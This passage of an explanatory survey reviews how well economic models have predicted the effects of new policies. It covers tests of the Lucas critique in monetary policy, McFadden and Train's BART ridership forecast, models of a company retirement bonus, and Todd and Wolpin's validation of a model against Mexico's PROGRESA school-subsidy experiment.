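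One of his cases, an economy in which people look far ahead, shows the difficulty. The coefficients on past inflation add up to 0.90 on average under the early rule and 0.73 under the later one, so inflation does become less persistent. But when these sums are estimated from 30 years of data, they vary from sample to sample with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.12, which gives their difference a standard deviation of about 0.13. The true shift of 0.17 is only 1.3 times that standard deviation, while a conventional test needs about twice. Halving the standard deviation would take four times as much data, or 120 years under each rule.

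Rudebusch emphasized the small size of the shifts more than the weakness of the test. The fitted equations gave similar forecasts whichever rule had produced the data, so ignoring the change would have made a forecaster only slightly less accurate. This held for the rules the Federal Reserve had followed and for typical estimates of how strongly spending responds to interest rates. When he roughly doubled that response, the test found a shift in up to 45 percent of samples. He also warned that an equation that remained stable through past changes may still be unsuitable for judging policies outside historical experience.

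Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, argued that the fault lay with the *superexogeneity test*, which economists had often used as evidence against Lucas. The test checks whether an equation for private behavior stayed the same when the policy rule changed. Lindé also used an artificial economy, and in his the critique mattered a good deal. In small samples, the test could not detect the shifts that he knew were there. Rudebusch replied that Lindé's economy does not behave much like the real one, and that his equations for consumption and the demand for money were too simple to be of current interest.

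Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found another reason the usual tests miss shifts. A new policy rule changes the size of an equation's errors as well as its coefficients. When a central bank raises its interest rate by less than the rise in inflation, higher expected inflation makes borrowing cheaper in real terms, which encourages spending and can cause the inflation people expected. The economy then has many possible paths, and inflation and output vary more. Rudebusch had excluded this case by raising the bank's early response to inflation above one. Lubik and Surico kept it, with a response of 0.4 before the change and 1.5 after. In their simulations, the typical error of the reduced-form inflation equation fell from 1.55 to 0.65.

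The Chow test assumes that errors are equally large in both periods. If they are not, the test can miss a real change in the coefficients. Lubik and Surico compared it with a test that allows for unequal errors, first in samples about as long as the real ones (82 quarters before the policy change and 61 after) and then in samples with 150 quarters in each period.

| Share of simulations in which the test found the shift | Chow test | Corrected test | Corrected test, longer samples |
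|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation equation | 9% | 45% | 78% |
| Output equation | 3% | 17% | 12% |

Even the corrected test missed the shift in the inflation equation more than half the time in samples of realistic length. More data did not help with the output equation, perhaps because the policy change barely affected it.

On actual US data from 1960 to 2005, the Chow test found no shift in the inflation or output equations. A corrected test found shifts in both equations and in the policy rule. Lubik and Surico date the shifts to 1980 for the policy rule, 1981 for the inflation equation and 1983 for the output equation. This is the best evidence here for Lucas's first prediction, and it weakens the earlier negative findings, many of which came from tests that could easily have missed a shift.

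The timing alone does not show that policy was the cause, since the economy may also have had smaller shocks after 1980. Lubik and Surico also simulated smaller shocks, which made inflation and output steadier but left inflation about as persistent as before. Changing the policy rule cut a measure of inflation's persistence from 0.69 to 0.29, which is closer to what happened in the United States. They acknowledge that their results depend on their model.

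### Structural parameters that drifted

Lucas's second prediction concerns the parameters that are supposed to stay fixed. In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2007) estimated a structural model of the US economy in which parameters could change over time and people took this into account. They found strong evidence that both the policy rule and the parameters for how firms and households set prices changed. The pricing parameters also moved with inflation.

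Many models of this kind use the economist Guillermo Calvo's assumption that every firm has the same fixed chance of changing its price in any quarter. If the chance is one in four, a price lasts a year on average. A firm that waits a year finds its price about 2 percent behind the others when inflation is 2 percent, but about 12 percent behind when inflation is 12 percent, which gives it a much stronger reason to change its price sooner. The chance summarizes firms' decisions under one inflation regime, so it should change under another, as Lucas said of the old models' θ. The drift therefore supports his reasoning but undermines models that treat the chance as structural.

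Drift in the equations that describe households is harder to explain in this way. Inoue and Rossi (2007) developed a procedure for finding which of a model's parameters are unstable. They applied it to the calmer period after the high inflation of the 1970s and traced the instability mainly to the policy rule and the equations for spending. The spending equations include the *Euler equation*, which describes how households choose between spending now and later, and so contains their preference parameters. Hurtado, in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, also found drift in most parameters of a model built from individual decisions.

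Estrella and Fuhrer point out that a structural model can become unstable because it specifies the wrong goals or constraints, or because it misdescribes how people form expectations. Any of these errors can appear as movement in a parameter labeled "preference," so such movement does not prove that people's tastes changed. Whatever the cause, a forecaster's estimate from the old regime is wrong under the new one.

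### One household standing in for many

Estimated preference parameters can also change with policy even when no one's preferences change. Most large structural models describe the whole population as a single representative household. In *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and Policy (In)variance of DSGE Model Parameters*, Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2013) examined how this simplification affects forecasts of the effects of fiscal policy, such as changes in taxes.

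Chang and colleagues simulated an economy of many households with different wealth and earnings. Each household's productivity fluctuates in ways it cannot fully insure against, and its members either work or do not, with no choice of hours. The researchers ran this economy under several fiscal policies and fitted a representative-household model to its aggregate data. The estimated preferences changed with the policy, and the resulting forecast errors were large compared with the margin of error that the fitted model implied.

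A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 people each have a minimum hourly pay, after tax, at which they will work. The minimum is below $16 for 650 of them, between $16 and $18 for 50, and between $18 and $20 for 300.

| Fall in pay after tax | People working before | People working after | Fall in pay | Fall in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 to $18 | 1,000 | 700 | 10% | 30% |
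| $18 to $16 | 700 | 650 | 11% | 7% |

An economist who saw pay vary between $18 and $20 would conclude that the representative household is very sensitive to pay. If a tax then brought pay down to $18, they would greatly overestimate the effect of a further cut. The minimum pay each person would work for hasn't changed, but many people have a minimum between $18 and $20 and few have one just below $18.

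The representative household's preferences thus partly describe how people are distributed, and policy can change which part of that distribution matters. Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2010) report in an earlier version, *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*, that the simplification also produces apparent random shifts in the representative household's tastes. The obvious remedy is to model different households separately, but Chang and colleagues accept that this is not always feasible.

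### Small changes and expected changes

Eric Leeper and Tao Zha defended reduced-form forecasts for small enough policy changes. As Lubik and Surico describe their position, a "modest" change in policy does not alter people's behavior enough for an economist to detect. The Federal Reserve never follows its rule exactly, so people are used to small surprises and do not conclude from each one that the rule has changed.

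The defense covers short, small departures from past policy, and gets weaker the longer a departure lasts. Suppose that in any quarter a central bank's rate is equally likely to be above or below what people expected. The chance of two high surprises in a row is one in four, so they would give people little reason to suspect a new rule. The chance of eight in a row is one in 256, and by then most people would suspect one.

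Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, faced this limit. Using data available at the end of 2005, they asked what path of interest rates over the next eight quarters would best have stabilized US inflation and output. If the central bank could follow the path only by surprising people, the best rates were well above those it actually set. But this required large surprises for several quarters in a row, and they concede that people would become less likely to be surprised.

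Another objection is that Lucas's remedy is vulnerable to his own critique. The remedy compares one lasting rule with another, as if people never thought the rule might change. Rudebusch credits Christopher Sims with arguing in 1982 that this is unrealistic, because people who have seen rules change will assign probabilities to several possible rules. Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon made the same argument against Lucas.

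Suppose inflation is 2 percent under a strict central bank and 8 percent under a lax one, and firms see a 10 percent chance that the strict bank will turn lax next year. The firms will plan for average inflation of 2.6 percent. A model that treats the strict rule as permanent will predict that they plan for 2 percent, and it will make this error every year, even if the bank stays strict.

Lucas's investment example handles policy changes by having firms attach probabilities to the tax credit being switched on or off, which makes the switching part of the regime. Extending this to monetary policy means estimating what people believed about rules the central bank had not yet adopted, and past data provide little evidence of those beliefs. If people in the 1970s already thought a stricter central bank was likely, the reduced-form equations would also have shifted less when one arrived.

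Lubik and Surico add that structural models usually take the central bank's rule as given instead of deriving it from what the bank wants. Such models may leave out part of the decision problem, which was Lucas's criticism of the older models.

### Forecasting a new rule from past surprises and announcements

Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf showed in 2023 that an economist can sometimes forecast the effects of a new policy rule without estimating anyone's preferences. Kitagawa and Martinalli say the result holds for a large class of linear models, in which effects add up and doubling a cause doubles its effect. The economist needs to know how the economy responded to several distinct policy shocks, including news about future interest rates.

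The idea is that people care about the interest rates they face and expect to face, whatever rule produces them. Suppose that raising the rate by one point this year, with no change next year, lowers this year's inflation by 0.2 points, and that news of a rate one point higher next year, with no change this year, lowers it by 0.3 points. If an oil shock raised inflation by 2 points under the old rule, an economist can add the two responses to estimate what would have happened under a rule that made rates one point higher in both years. Together they lower inflation by 0.5 points, so it would have risen by 1.5 points.

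This approach answers Lucas's main objection because the forecast includes the change in what people expect. Like Marschak's argument about a new tax, it uses observations of how people reacted to similar expectations in the past instead of estimates of their preferences. It would fail in Lucas's inflation example, where a policy that makes the general price level more variable also changes how suppliers interpret a price rise, so combining past responses would give the wrong forecast.

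The method also needs a separate response for each future date at which the new rule would change the expected interest rate, but economists can usually identify only a few. Kitagawa and Martinalli had three for their eight-quarter problem, and these fixed the announced path only at certain dates.

Even where the method works in principle, the estimated responses are uncertain, yet economists usually treat their best estimates as if they were the truth. In simulations based on US monetary policy, Kitagawa and Martinalli compared this practice with choosing the path that does best on average over all plausible estimates. They measured how far each choice fell short of the best possible one. The median shortfall from the usual practice was almost eight times as large as the shortfall from averaging for policies carried out through surprises, and three times as large for announced policies.

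If the central bank announced its policy in advance, the path that did best on average for 2006 and 2007 was a moderate rise in rates followed by cuts. The usual practice gave a path with a different shape, and that path changed sign depending on whether the bank announced its policy or relied on surprises.

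## Two early forecasts: San Francisco's rail system and a retirement bonus

The monetary studies looked for shifts in data that already included the new policy. Todd and Wolpin name two early studies that used a harder test, held-out policy validation. One predicted how many commuters would ride a railway that had not yet opened, and the other predicted how many workers would accept a bonus for retiring.

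### Commuters as bundles of minutes and dollars

Around 1970, planners forecast city travel mainly with gravity models. These divide a city into zones and assume that traffic between two zones grows with their size and falls with the travel time between them. McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that it was very hard to get relevant answers about a new rail line from these models. In 1971 he proposed modeling the choices of individual travelers instead. The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) was then under construction around San Francisco, so he set out to forecast its ridership. His team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973 and interviewed them again in 1975, when the trains were running.

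He used a *random-utility model*, in which each traveler picks the option with the highest utility but the researcher can measure only part of that utility. The utility of option i is

U(i) = V(i) + e(i),

where V(i) depends on things the researcher can measure, such as minutes and dollars, and e(i) covers everything else, such as a fondness for reading on the bus. The researcher treats e(i) as random. If it is independent from one option to the next and follows what statisticians call an extreme value distribution, the probability that a traveler chooses option i is

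P(i) = exp(V(i)) / [exp(V(1)) + exp(V(2)) + … + exp(V(n))].

This is the *multinomial logit* formula. Kenneth Train, an economist on the project, reported one version in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (1977). He estimated it from 771 workers who drove alone, shared a car, walked to a bus or drove to a bus. Each minute of walking lowered V by 0.0689, and each minute on a bus by 0.0259. Ten more minutes of walking therefore halved an option's exp(V). The workers' response to cost implies that they would have given up about 2.4 hours' after-tax pay to avoid an hour of walking.

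A made-up example shows how the formula handles a new option. A commuter has V = 1 for driving and V = 0 for the bus. A rail line then opens that is like the bus, except that the trip involves 20 minutes less riding and 10 minutes more walking. With Train's weights, V for rail is 0.518 − 0.689 = −0.171.

| | exp(V) | Probability before the train | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2.72 | 73.1% | 59.6% |
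| Bus | 1.00 | 26.9% | 21.9% |
| Train | 0.84 | – | 18.5% |

The calculation requires no data on train passengers. As in Marschak's argument about a new tax, people's past responses to travel time and cost substitute for the missing data.

### What the 6.3 percent left out

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden describes it as loosely based on gravity models, "with a dollop of BART boosterism". He gives his own forecast as 6.3 percent and the actual share in 1975 as 6.2 percent. Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden* repeats these figures, which made the forecast famous. But McFadden wrote that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated bus use and people's willingness to walk to public transport.

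Train's figures show something other than errors that happened to cancel, though such errors would explain the remark. His model treated BART as three options, depending on whether people reached the station on foot, by bus or by car. He published one comparison with all the options and another without walking to BART.

| Share of commuters (%) | Predicted, all options | Actual, all options | Predicted, without walking to BART | Actual, without walking to BART |
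|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drove alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Shared a car | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5 | 0.6 | – | – |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| BART, reached by car | 3.9 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| All BART | 12.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

With all options included, the model predicted nearly twice as many BART riders as there were. It overpredicted walking to BART by 6.9 percentage points and underpredicted the other two ways of getting there by a combined 1.4 points, so the errors offset each other very little.

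For the second comparison, Train removed walking to BART from the model and dropped the four people in the sample who had walked there. The results match every entry in the table in McFadden's 2002 article, which does not mention the exclusion. The well-known 6.3 percent is therefore a prediction for commuters who did not walk to BART, and Train calculated it after the data had shown that the model was badly wrong about walking.

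The exclusion can be justified. If the logit formula is right, removing one option leaves the relative shares of the others unchanged, so the remaining predictions are still a fair test. The prediction for people who drove to a station was good, at 5.3 percent against 5.2. But dropping the worst of seven predictions after seeing the results will nearly always improve the score, so the forecast of 12.3 percent is the better measure of how the model did on a new option. That forecast was still closer to the actual result than the official 15 percent.

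Both comparisons also used commuters' circumstances as recorded after BART opened. A planner making the forecast years earlier would have had to predict those too.

### Red buses, blue buses and the walk to the station

Train looked for the cause of the error, starting with a known weakness of the logit formula. Suppose that half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. A company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. Half the commuters should keep driving, and the rest should split between the buses. The formula instead predicts that a third will choose each option, because it gives the blue bus its own independent random term, as if disliking the red bus made a commuter no less likely to enjoy the blue one.

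This follows from the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), the property that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on which other options exist. In the made-up example, the commuter is 2.72 times as likely to drive as to take the bus, before and after the train opens. The train takes 18.5 percent of the car's share and the same percentage of the bus's, even though a train is more like a bus than a car.

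IIA also allowed Train to add new options without any data on how they compete with the old ones. The assumption causes the most error when a new option closely resembles an existing one. BART added three public transport options to the two that commuters already had, so Train expected the model to predict too many transit riders, and it overpredicted them by 37 percent.

He then tried two models without IIA. In both, a commuter first chooses between driving alone, sharing a car and taking transit, and then picks a kind of transit. The first model rates transit as a whole by the commuter's most likely transit option, so adding a blue bus would take nobody out of a car. The second rates it by the combined appeal of all the transit options. The first overpredicted transit use by 35 percent and the second by 22 percent. Train concluded that IIA was not the main cause of the overprediction, though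 the second model removed about two-fifths of it. Economists kept using models of this family, including to forecast which schools families in Boston would choose.

Some of the error came from the walking times used as inputs to the model. Train took the 1975 times from a computer simulation of the transit network planned for 1980. He had removed the bus lines that did not exist yet, but had not lengthened the walks to match. The average walk to a bus was 1.78 times as long in the earlier data as in the later data, although bus service had hardly changed. The understated walking times made the bus look too attractive. The walking times to BART stations were more accurate, so this problem does not explain the largest error.

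That error seems to have come from something the model did not measure. When Train refitted the model to data from after the opening, he found no significant difference in how people valued a minute of riding, waiting or walking for BART and for the bus. But the model also has a constant for each option, which captures the average effect of everything unmeasured. His forecast had assumed that the constant was the same for walking to BART as for walking to a bus, but in the new data it was significantly lower for BART.

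Like the stigma in Todd and Wolpin's welfare example, the commuters' dislike of walking to BART could not show up in the old data. Train called his conclusions tentative and planned to repeat the tests with better data on walking times. McFadden later recommended asking people what they would choose in carefully designed hypothetical situations, to learn how they see a new product before it exists.

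### A bonus for leaving within the year

McFadden also came to doubt that people pursue their interests as consistently as economic theory assumes. He thought simple models of self-interest are often roughly right because people learn rules that keep them from obvious mistakes. If so, a model that assumes people calculate less may predict their behavior just as well. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise tested this in *Three Models of Retirement* (1992), using records from a large US company.

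In 1982 the company unexpectedly offered its nonmanagerial office workers a bonus of 3 to 12 months' salary if they retired that year. The offer was open to workers aged 55 to 65 who had earned pension rights and to everyone over 65. Lumsdaine and colleagues had records for 993 men aged 50 or over. They estimated each model from departures in 1980, then predicted what share of the 800 men still at the company in 1982 would leave that year at each age.

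The regular pension already gave workers financial reasons to leave at some ages and not others. If one 50-year-old with 20 years of service stayed until 55 instead of leaving just before, the value of his retirement benefits would rise from about $33,000 to $56,000. After age 62 or 63, he would gain almost nothing by working, because the benefits he lost would nearly cancel his wages. The models could use such differences to estimate how workers weigh money against work.

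In the *option value model*, a worker calculates what retiring at each possible age would be worth to him. He stays if some later age is better than now. Leaving out random influences and the chance of dying, the value at age t of retiring at age r is

V(r) = sum of β^(s−t) × Y(s)^γ over the working years + sum of β^(s−t) × [k × B(s)]^γ over the retired years,

where Y(s) is his wage at age s and B(s) his retirement benefits. The preference parameters are β, the weight on next year relative to this year, γ, which determines how fast extra income loses value, and k, the value of a dollar without work relative to a dollar with work. Lumsdaine and colleagues estimated them at 0.895, 0.61 and 1.48.

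The *dynamic programming model* is closer to full rationality, because the worker also takes into account that he can change his mind. Suppose retiring now is worth 105 to him and retiring next year is worth 100. Staying on beyond next year will be worth 120 if his health is good and 80 if it is bad, with equal chances, so it is worth 100 on average. In the option value model he retires now, because 105 is more than 100. In the dynamic programming model he takes into account that he can work one more year and then decide, staying on for 120 if his health is good and retiring for 100 if it is bad. That is worth 110 on average, so he keeps working.

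The third model, a *probit*, is a standard statistical formula for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Lumsdaine and colleagues tried ten versions, with different combinations of pension and Social Security benefits, next year's wage, age and other variables. Most versions cover only one year ahead.

### Good predictions from two models, poor ones from the third

The bonus roughly doubled departures. The table compares the actual departure rates with those predicted by the option value model and one version of the dynamic programming model.

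| Age | Left in 1981 (%) | Left in 1982 (%) | Option value prediction for 1982 (%) | Dynamic programming prediction for 1982 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 10.7 |
| 56 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 57 | 6.6 | 10.5 | 23.2 | 26.4 |
| 58 | 3.6 | 17.5 | 29.9 | 38.4 |
| 59 | 1.4 | 35.2 | 33.5 | 43.0 |
| 60 | 11.3 | 42.5 | 42.4 | 52.4 |
| 61 | 15.9 | 50.8 | 44.8 | 60.4 |
| 62 | 28.1 | 56.6 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
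| 63 | 27.6 | 65.2 | 44.4 | 69.3 |
| 64 | 36.7 | 71.4 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| 65 | 60.0 | 89.5 | 45.4 | 54.3 |

A simple baseline is to assume that 1982 would look like 1981. With each age weighted equally, the baseline's average error is 22.8 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the option value model and 12.8 for dynamic programming. Both models therefore captured much of the effect. But at ages 55 to 57, the bonus changed little and the baseline was more accurate than either model.

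The models also failed to predict a jump in departures at age 65 in both 1980 and 1982. Lumsdaine and colleagues attributed the jump to an effect of reaching 65 that is unrelated to earnings or benefits.

The probit models did much worse, although some of them fitted the 1980 data very well. The next table gives each model's chi-square statistic, which measures the gap between predicted and actual departures across ages (lower is better).

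| Model | Misfit in 1980, used for estimation | Misfit in 1982, under the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Option value | 53.5 | 37.5 |
| Dynamic programming, extreme value version | 38.2 | 33.5 |
| Dynamic programming, normal version | 40.7 | 25.0 |
| Probit with benefits and next year's wage | 28.2 | 67.5 |
| Probit with a precalculated option value and age | 35.5 | 108.2 |

The probit with benefits and wages fit the 1980 data best of the five models but greatly overpredicted departures under the bonus, so an economist who chose by that fit would have picked the wrong model. The probit with age predicted almost no response to the bonus. Age predicts departures well under the regular pension, partly because the pension's incentives depend on age. A bonus changes the incentives without changing anyone's age, so a model that explains departures by age will miss the bonus's effect, as Lucas's argument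 implies.

Looking further ahead than one year improved the predictions a great deal, while the extra calculation in dynamic programming made much less difference. Lumsdaine and colleagues concluded that dynamic programming described behavior no better than the simpler option value rule, and saw a slight advantage for the option value model under the bonus. Their chi-square statistics, however, slightly favor dynamic programming. The results are too close to show which model is better, but they give little reason to assume that the most rational model will predict best. In a survey of retirement research, Belloni (2008) recounts that economists at first regarded the option value rule as an imperfect solution to the dynamic programming problem. Its supporters replied that most people may be unable to work out the full solution.

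The comparison does not isolate the effect of rationality, because the models also differ in other ways. The option value model lets unmeasured influences on a worker persist from year to year, while these dynamic programming models treat them as new each year. The test was also not blind. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise mention in a later paper that they had already used a temporary retirement offer to test the option value model in 1990 and 1991.

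In a comment published with the 1992 study, the benefits consultant Sylvester Schieber pointed out that the records covered departures from the company, not retirements, so some workers may have taken the bonus and found another job. He also noted that the models were tested on how many workers would leave, while an employer needs to know which ones. He suspected that such offers tend to attract the most capable workers, who can find work elsewhere. Schieber proposed a simpler rule, in which workers look at former colleagues who live comfortably in retirement and leave once their own situation is similar.

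### Similar forecasts, different preferences

The two versions of the dynamic programming model differ only in the assumed distribution of the random influences. They gave similar predictions of how workers would respond to the bonus but very different estimates of their preferences, so a successful forecast did not establish what the workers wanted. In the extreme value version, workers give next year's income 62 percent of the weight they give this year's, compared with 92 percent in the normal version. A dollar received in retirement is worth as much to them as $1.88 earned by working in one version and $2.98 in the other.

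This matters when the models are used for another policy. Lumsdaine and colleagues simulated raising the minimum age for claiming Social Security, the US public pension, from 62 to 65.

| Model | Leave at age 62 under the existing rule (%) | Leave at age 62 under the new rule (%) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option value | 26.2 | 21.8 | 17% |
| Dynamic programming, extreme value version | 26.9 | 17.7 | 34% |
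| Dynamic programming, normal version | 24.1 | 20.5 | 15% |

All three models predicted a large response to the bonus, but for the new rule, one implies an effect about twice as large as the others do.

An error about constraints can matter even more. Many studies of Social Security had no data on company pensions. When Lumsdaine and colleagues estimated the normal version without the company pension, the predicted departure rate at 62 fell from 29.1 to 8.1 percent under the new rule. Workers in that model had no other pension to retire on, so losing Social Security at 62 appeared to keep most of them at work.

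## Forecasting a school subsidy in Mexico from families who never received it

In 1997, the Mexican government began paying poor rural families to keep their children in school through a program called PROGRESA. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (2003), Todd and Wolpin tried to forecast the effect of the payments using only families who had not received any. This was a harder test than the retirement bonus because the office workers' regular pension had already given them financial reasons to stay or leave, while in the Mexican villages school was free through grade 9 and nobody had received money for attending before the program. They published the study in 2006, but the figures here come from the 2003 version.

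### One schedule of payments, 506 villages

The payments rose with the child's grade, because older children can earn more outside school. In grades 7 to 9, payments were higher for girls, who had been less likely than boys to enroll.

| Grade | Monthly payment for a girl (pesos) | Monthly payment for a boy (pesos) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 105 | 105 |
| 6 | 135 | 135 |
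| 7 | 210 | 200 |
| 8 | 235 | 210 |
| 9 | 255 | 225 |

A child had to attend at least 85 percent of school days to keep the money. Families received about $55 a month on average from the whole program, roughly a quarter of their income. More than three-quarters of the $55 was for schooling.

To measure the subsidy's effect, the government randomly assigned 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998 and the other 186 to wait about two years. Surveyors interviewed every household in these villages before and after the payments began. Todd and Wolpin note that Mexican law did not allow different payments for different eligible families, so the experiment tested only one payment schedule.

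If families in the waiting villages had expected to join the program later, they might have kept their children in school in preparation, and the measured effect would have been too small. Officials took care not to tell these families that they would join. Todd and Wolpin's model, which assumes the families did not expect a subsidy, fit their behavior about equally well before and after the program began elsewhere.

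Before the program, nearly all children aged 7 to 11 were in school, but by age 15 only 48 percent of boys and 40 percent of girls were. Any large effect therefore had to come from older children.

### Lost wages as a stand-in for the subsidy

School was free, but it still cost families the wages their children could have earned. Let *y* be the family's other income, *w* the child's possible wage and *s* equal 1 if the child attends school and 0 if the child works. With a subsidy of *b*, the family can consume

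C = y + w(1 − s) + bs = (y + b) + (w − b)(1 − s).

This is the same step as in the welfare example. If a child could earn 500 pesos a month and the subsidy is 200, the family has the same choices as an unsubsidized family with 200 more in income and a child who could earn 300.

Todd and Wolpin use a one-year model to show what a researcher can learn from wages. Parents value a year of school at α pesos on average, and their individual values follow a normal distribution around α with a standard deviation of σ. A child attends if the parents' value exceeds the lost wage, so the share of children in school is

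Φ((α − w) / σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. A subsidy changes it to Φ((α − w + b) / σ).

Suppose that 84 percent of children who could earn 300 pesos attend school, compared with 50 percent of those who could earn 500. These shares imply that α is 500 and σ is 200. A subsidy of 100 should then raise attendance in the higher-wage group from 50 to 69 percent. If every child could earn 500, the researcher would see only the 50 percent attendance rate and could not tell whether a subsidy would change many families' decisions or few. The forecast therefore requires wages that differ between families and are unrelated to how much parents value school.

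Todd and Wolpin also tried the simple matching method on the Mexican data. They used the lowest wage paid to day laborers in a village as a measure of what a child there could earn, and compared families in the waiting villages with one another.

| Children | Forecast effect on enrollment (percentage points) | Measured effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Boys aged 12–13 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| Boys aged 14–15 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
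| All boys aged 12–15 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Girls aged 12–13 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Girls aged 14–15 | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| All girls aged 12–15 | 8.9 | 11.3 |

The forecast for all boys looks accurate only because the errors for the two age groups offset each other. The forecasts for girls are better, though too low. About 11 percent of the children had no match. For a subsidy one and a half times as large, about 60 percent of the boys had no match, so the method was of little use for predicting the effects of more generous programs.

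The matching method also leaves out children who neither study nor work for pay. At age 15, 44 percent of girls were at home and only 16 percent had paid work. In the example, a family in the program gets its 200 pesos only if the child attends school, but the matched family has an extra 200 whatever the child does. If the child works, the lower wage cancels the extra income. If the child stays at home, the matched family keeps the extra income, so the two families no longer face the same choice. To forecast for these children, a researcher has to specify what parents want.

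### Parents who plan ahead

In Todd and Wolpin's full model, a married couple decides each year whether to try for another child and what each child aged 6 to 15 will do. Every child can go to school or stay at home, and those aged 12 or over can also work for pay. The parents care about consumption, the number of children, how much schooling the children complete and the help a child at home provides. They dislike sending a child to a distant secondary school. They cannot save or borrow, and they know a child may fail a grade.

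The parents also look ahead, so the value of an option is its utility this year plus the discounted value of the best choices it leaves for later years. Todd and Wolpin calculate these values by *backward recursion*, starting from the last year the couple plans for and working back to their marriage.

Suppose a child has two grades left, the parents value completing grade 9 at 6,000 pesos, and each year of school costs them 4,000 in lost wages. The final year is worth 6,000 − 4,000 = 2,000, so a child who reaches it will finish. But the year before costs 4,000 and leads to a final year worth only 2,000, so the child leaves school. A subsidy of 1,500 a year raises the value of the final year to 3,500 and lowers the cost of the year before to 2,500, so the child stays for both. Parents who considered only the current year would not have responded, because 1,500 is far less than the lost wages.

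The real calculation is much larger. A couple with three children aged 12 to 15 has 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 possible choices in a single year. Todd and Wolpin excluded combinations that were rare in the data, which left 20 if the children were the same sex. There were still too many possible family histories to calculate values for each one, so they calculated them for 2,500 situations and used a fitted formula for the rest.

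They also allowed for three types of household that they could not tell apart directly from the surveys. Families of the largest type, 56 percent of the total, send about 85 percent of their 12- to 15-year-olds to school. Families of another type, 36 percent of the total, send half of their boys and 37 percent of their girls.

Todd and Wolpin estimated the model on families with no farmland of their own to work for profit. They used data on 1,362 families from the waiting villages and 1997 data, from before any payments, on 1,949 families from the treated villages. They held out the treated families' behavior in 1998. Holding out this data mattered because they had chosen the form of the utility function partly by how well it fit the other data.

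There was little evidence on children's wages. Only about 8 percent of children aged 12 to 15 worked for pay, and Todd and Wolpin's comparison of predicted and actual wages covers 114 boys and 49 girls. To estimate what children without paid work could have earned, they assumed that distance from a city affects children's wages but not how much parents value school. The model overpredicted working boys' wages by about 10 percent and working girls' wages by about 28 percent.

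### Attendance forecast well, the effect less well

The table compares the model's forecasts for the treated villages in 1998 with what happened. Children are "behind" if they have completed fewer grades than their age allows.

| Group | Number of children | Forecast attendance (%) | Actual attendance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–15 | 223 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| Boys aged 12–15 | 262 | 77.1 | 76.3 |
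| Girls aged 12–15, behind | 161 | 72.3 | 71.4 |
| Boys aged 12–15, behind | 190 | 72.9 | 71.6 |
| Girls aged 13–15, behind, finished grade 6 | 66 | 58.7 | 51.5 |
| Boys aged 13–15, behind, finished grade 6 | 96 | 66.7 | 58.3 |

For children aged 12 to 15 as a whole, the attendance forecasts were within one percentage point. Repeating the 1997 rates would have missed by 11.5 points for girls and 6.8 for boys. The model did worse for children who were behind in school but had finished grade 6, overpredicting attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys. These children matter a good deal to a program of this kind because many families at this point stop giving up a child's wages for school.

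But the government wanted to know how much the subsidy would change attendance, and the model forecast this less accurately. The experiment allows three measurements of the effect: the gap between treated and waiting villages in 1998, the change in the treated villages since 1997, and that change minus the change in the waiting villages. Todd and Wolpin also made three forecasts, one for each set of families without the subsidy. For each, they subtracted the families' actual attendance without the subsidy from the attendance the model predicted with it.

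| Group | Forecast effect (percentage points) | Measured effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–15 | 6.4 to 10.1 | 7.9 to 11.5 |
| Boys aged 12–15 | 7.7 to 10.8 | 3.1 to 6.8 |
| Girls aged 13–15, behind, finished grade 6 | 16.2 to 25.9 | 7.1 to 21.2 |
| Boys aged 13–15, behind, finished grade 6 | 13.7 to 19.0 | 0.8 to 5.7 |

The forecasts for girls are close, but those for boys are too high. A model can correctly predict attendance with the subsidy but get the subsidy's effect wrong if it misjudges attendance without it. Todd and Wolpin also report how much the subsidy raises attendance in the model, so readers can separate the two errors.

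| Aged 12–15, in 1998 | Attendance without the subsidy (%) | Attendance with the subsidy (%) | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys, experiment | 72.5 | 76.3 | 3.8 |
| Boys, model | 65.0 | 77.1 | 12.1 |
| Girls, experiment | 66.5 | 74.4 | 7.9 |
| Girls, model | 63.2 | 74.9 | 11.7 |

For boys, the model's prediction of attendance without the subsidy was 7.5 points too low, and its prediction of the subsidy's effect was 8.3 points too high. These errors nearly cancelled, so its forecast of attendance with the subsidy was off by only 0.8 points. The same happened to a smaller degree for girls. Judging the model only by its forecast of attendance with the subsidy would therefore make it seem much better at predicting the subsidy's effect than it was.

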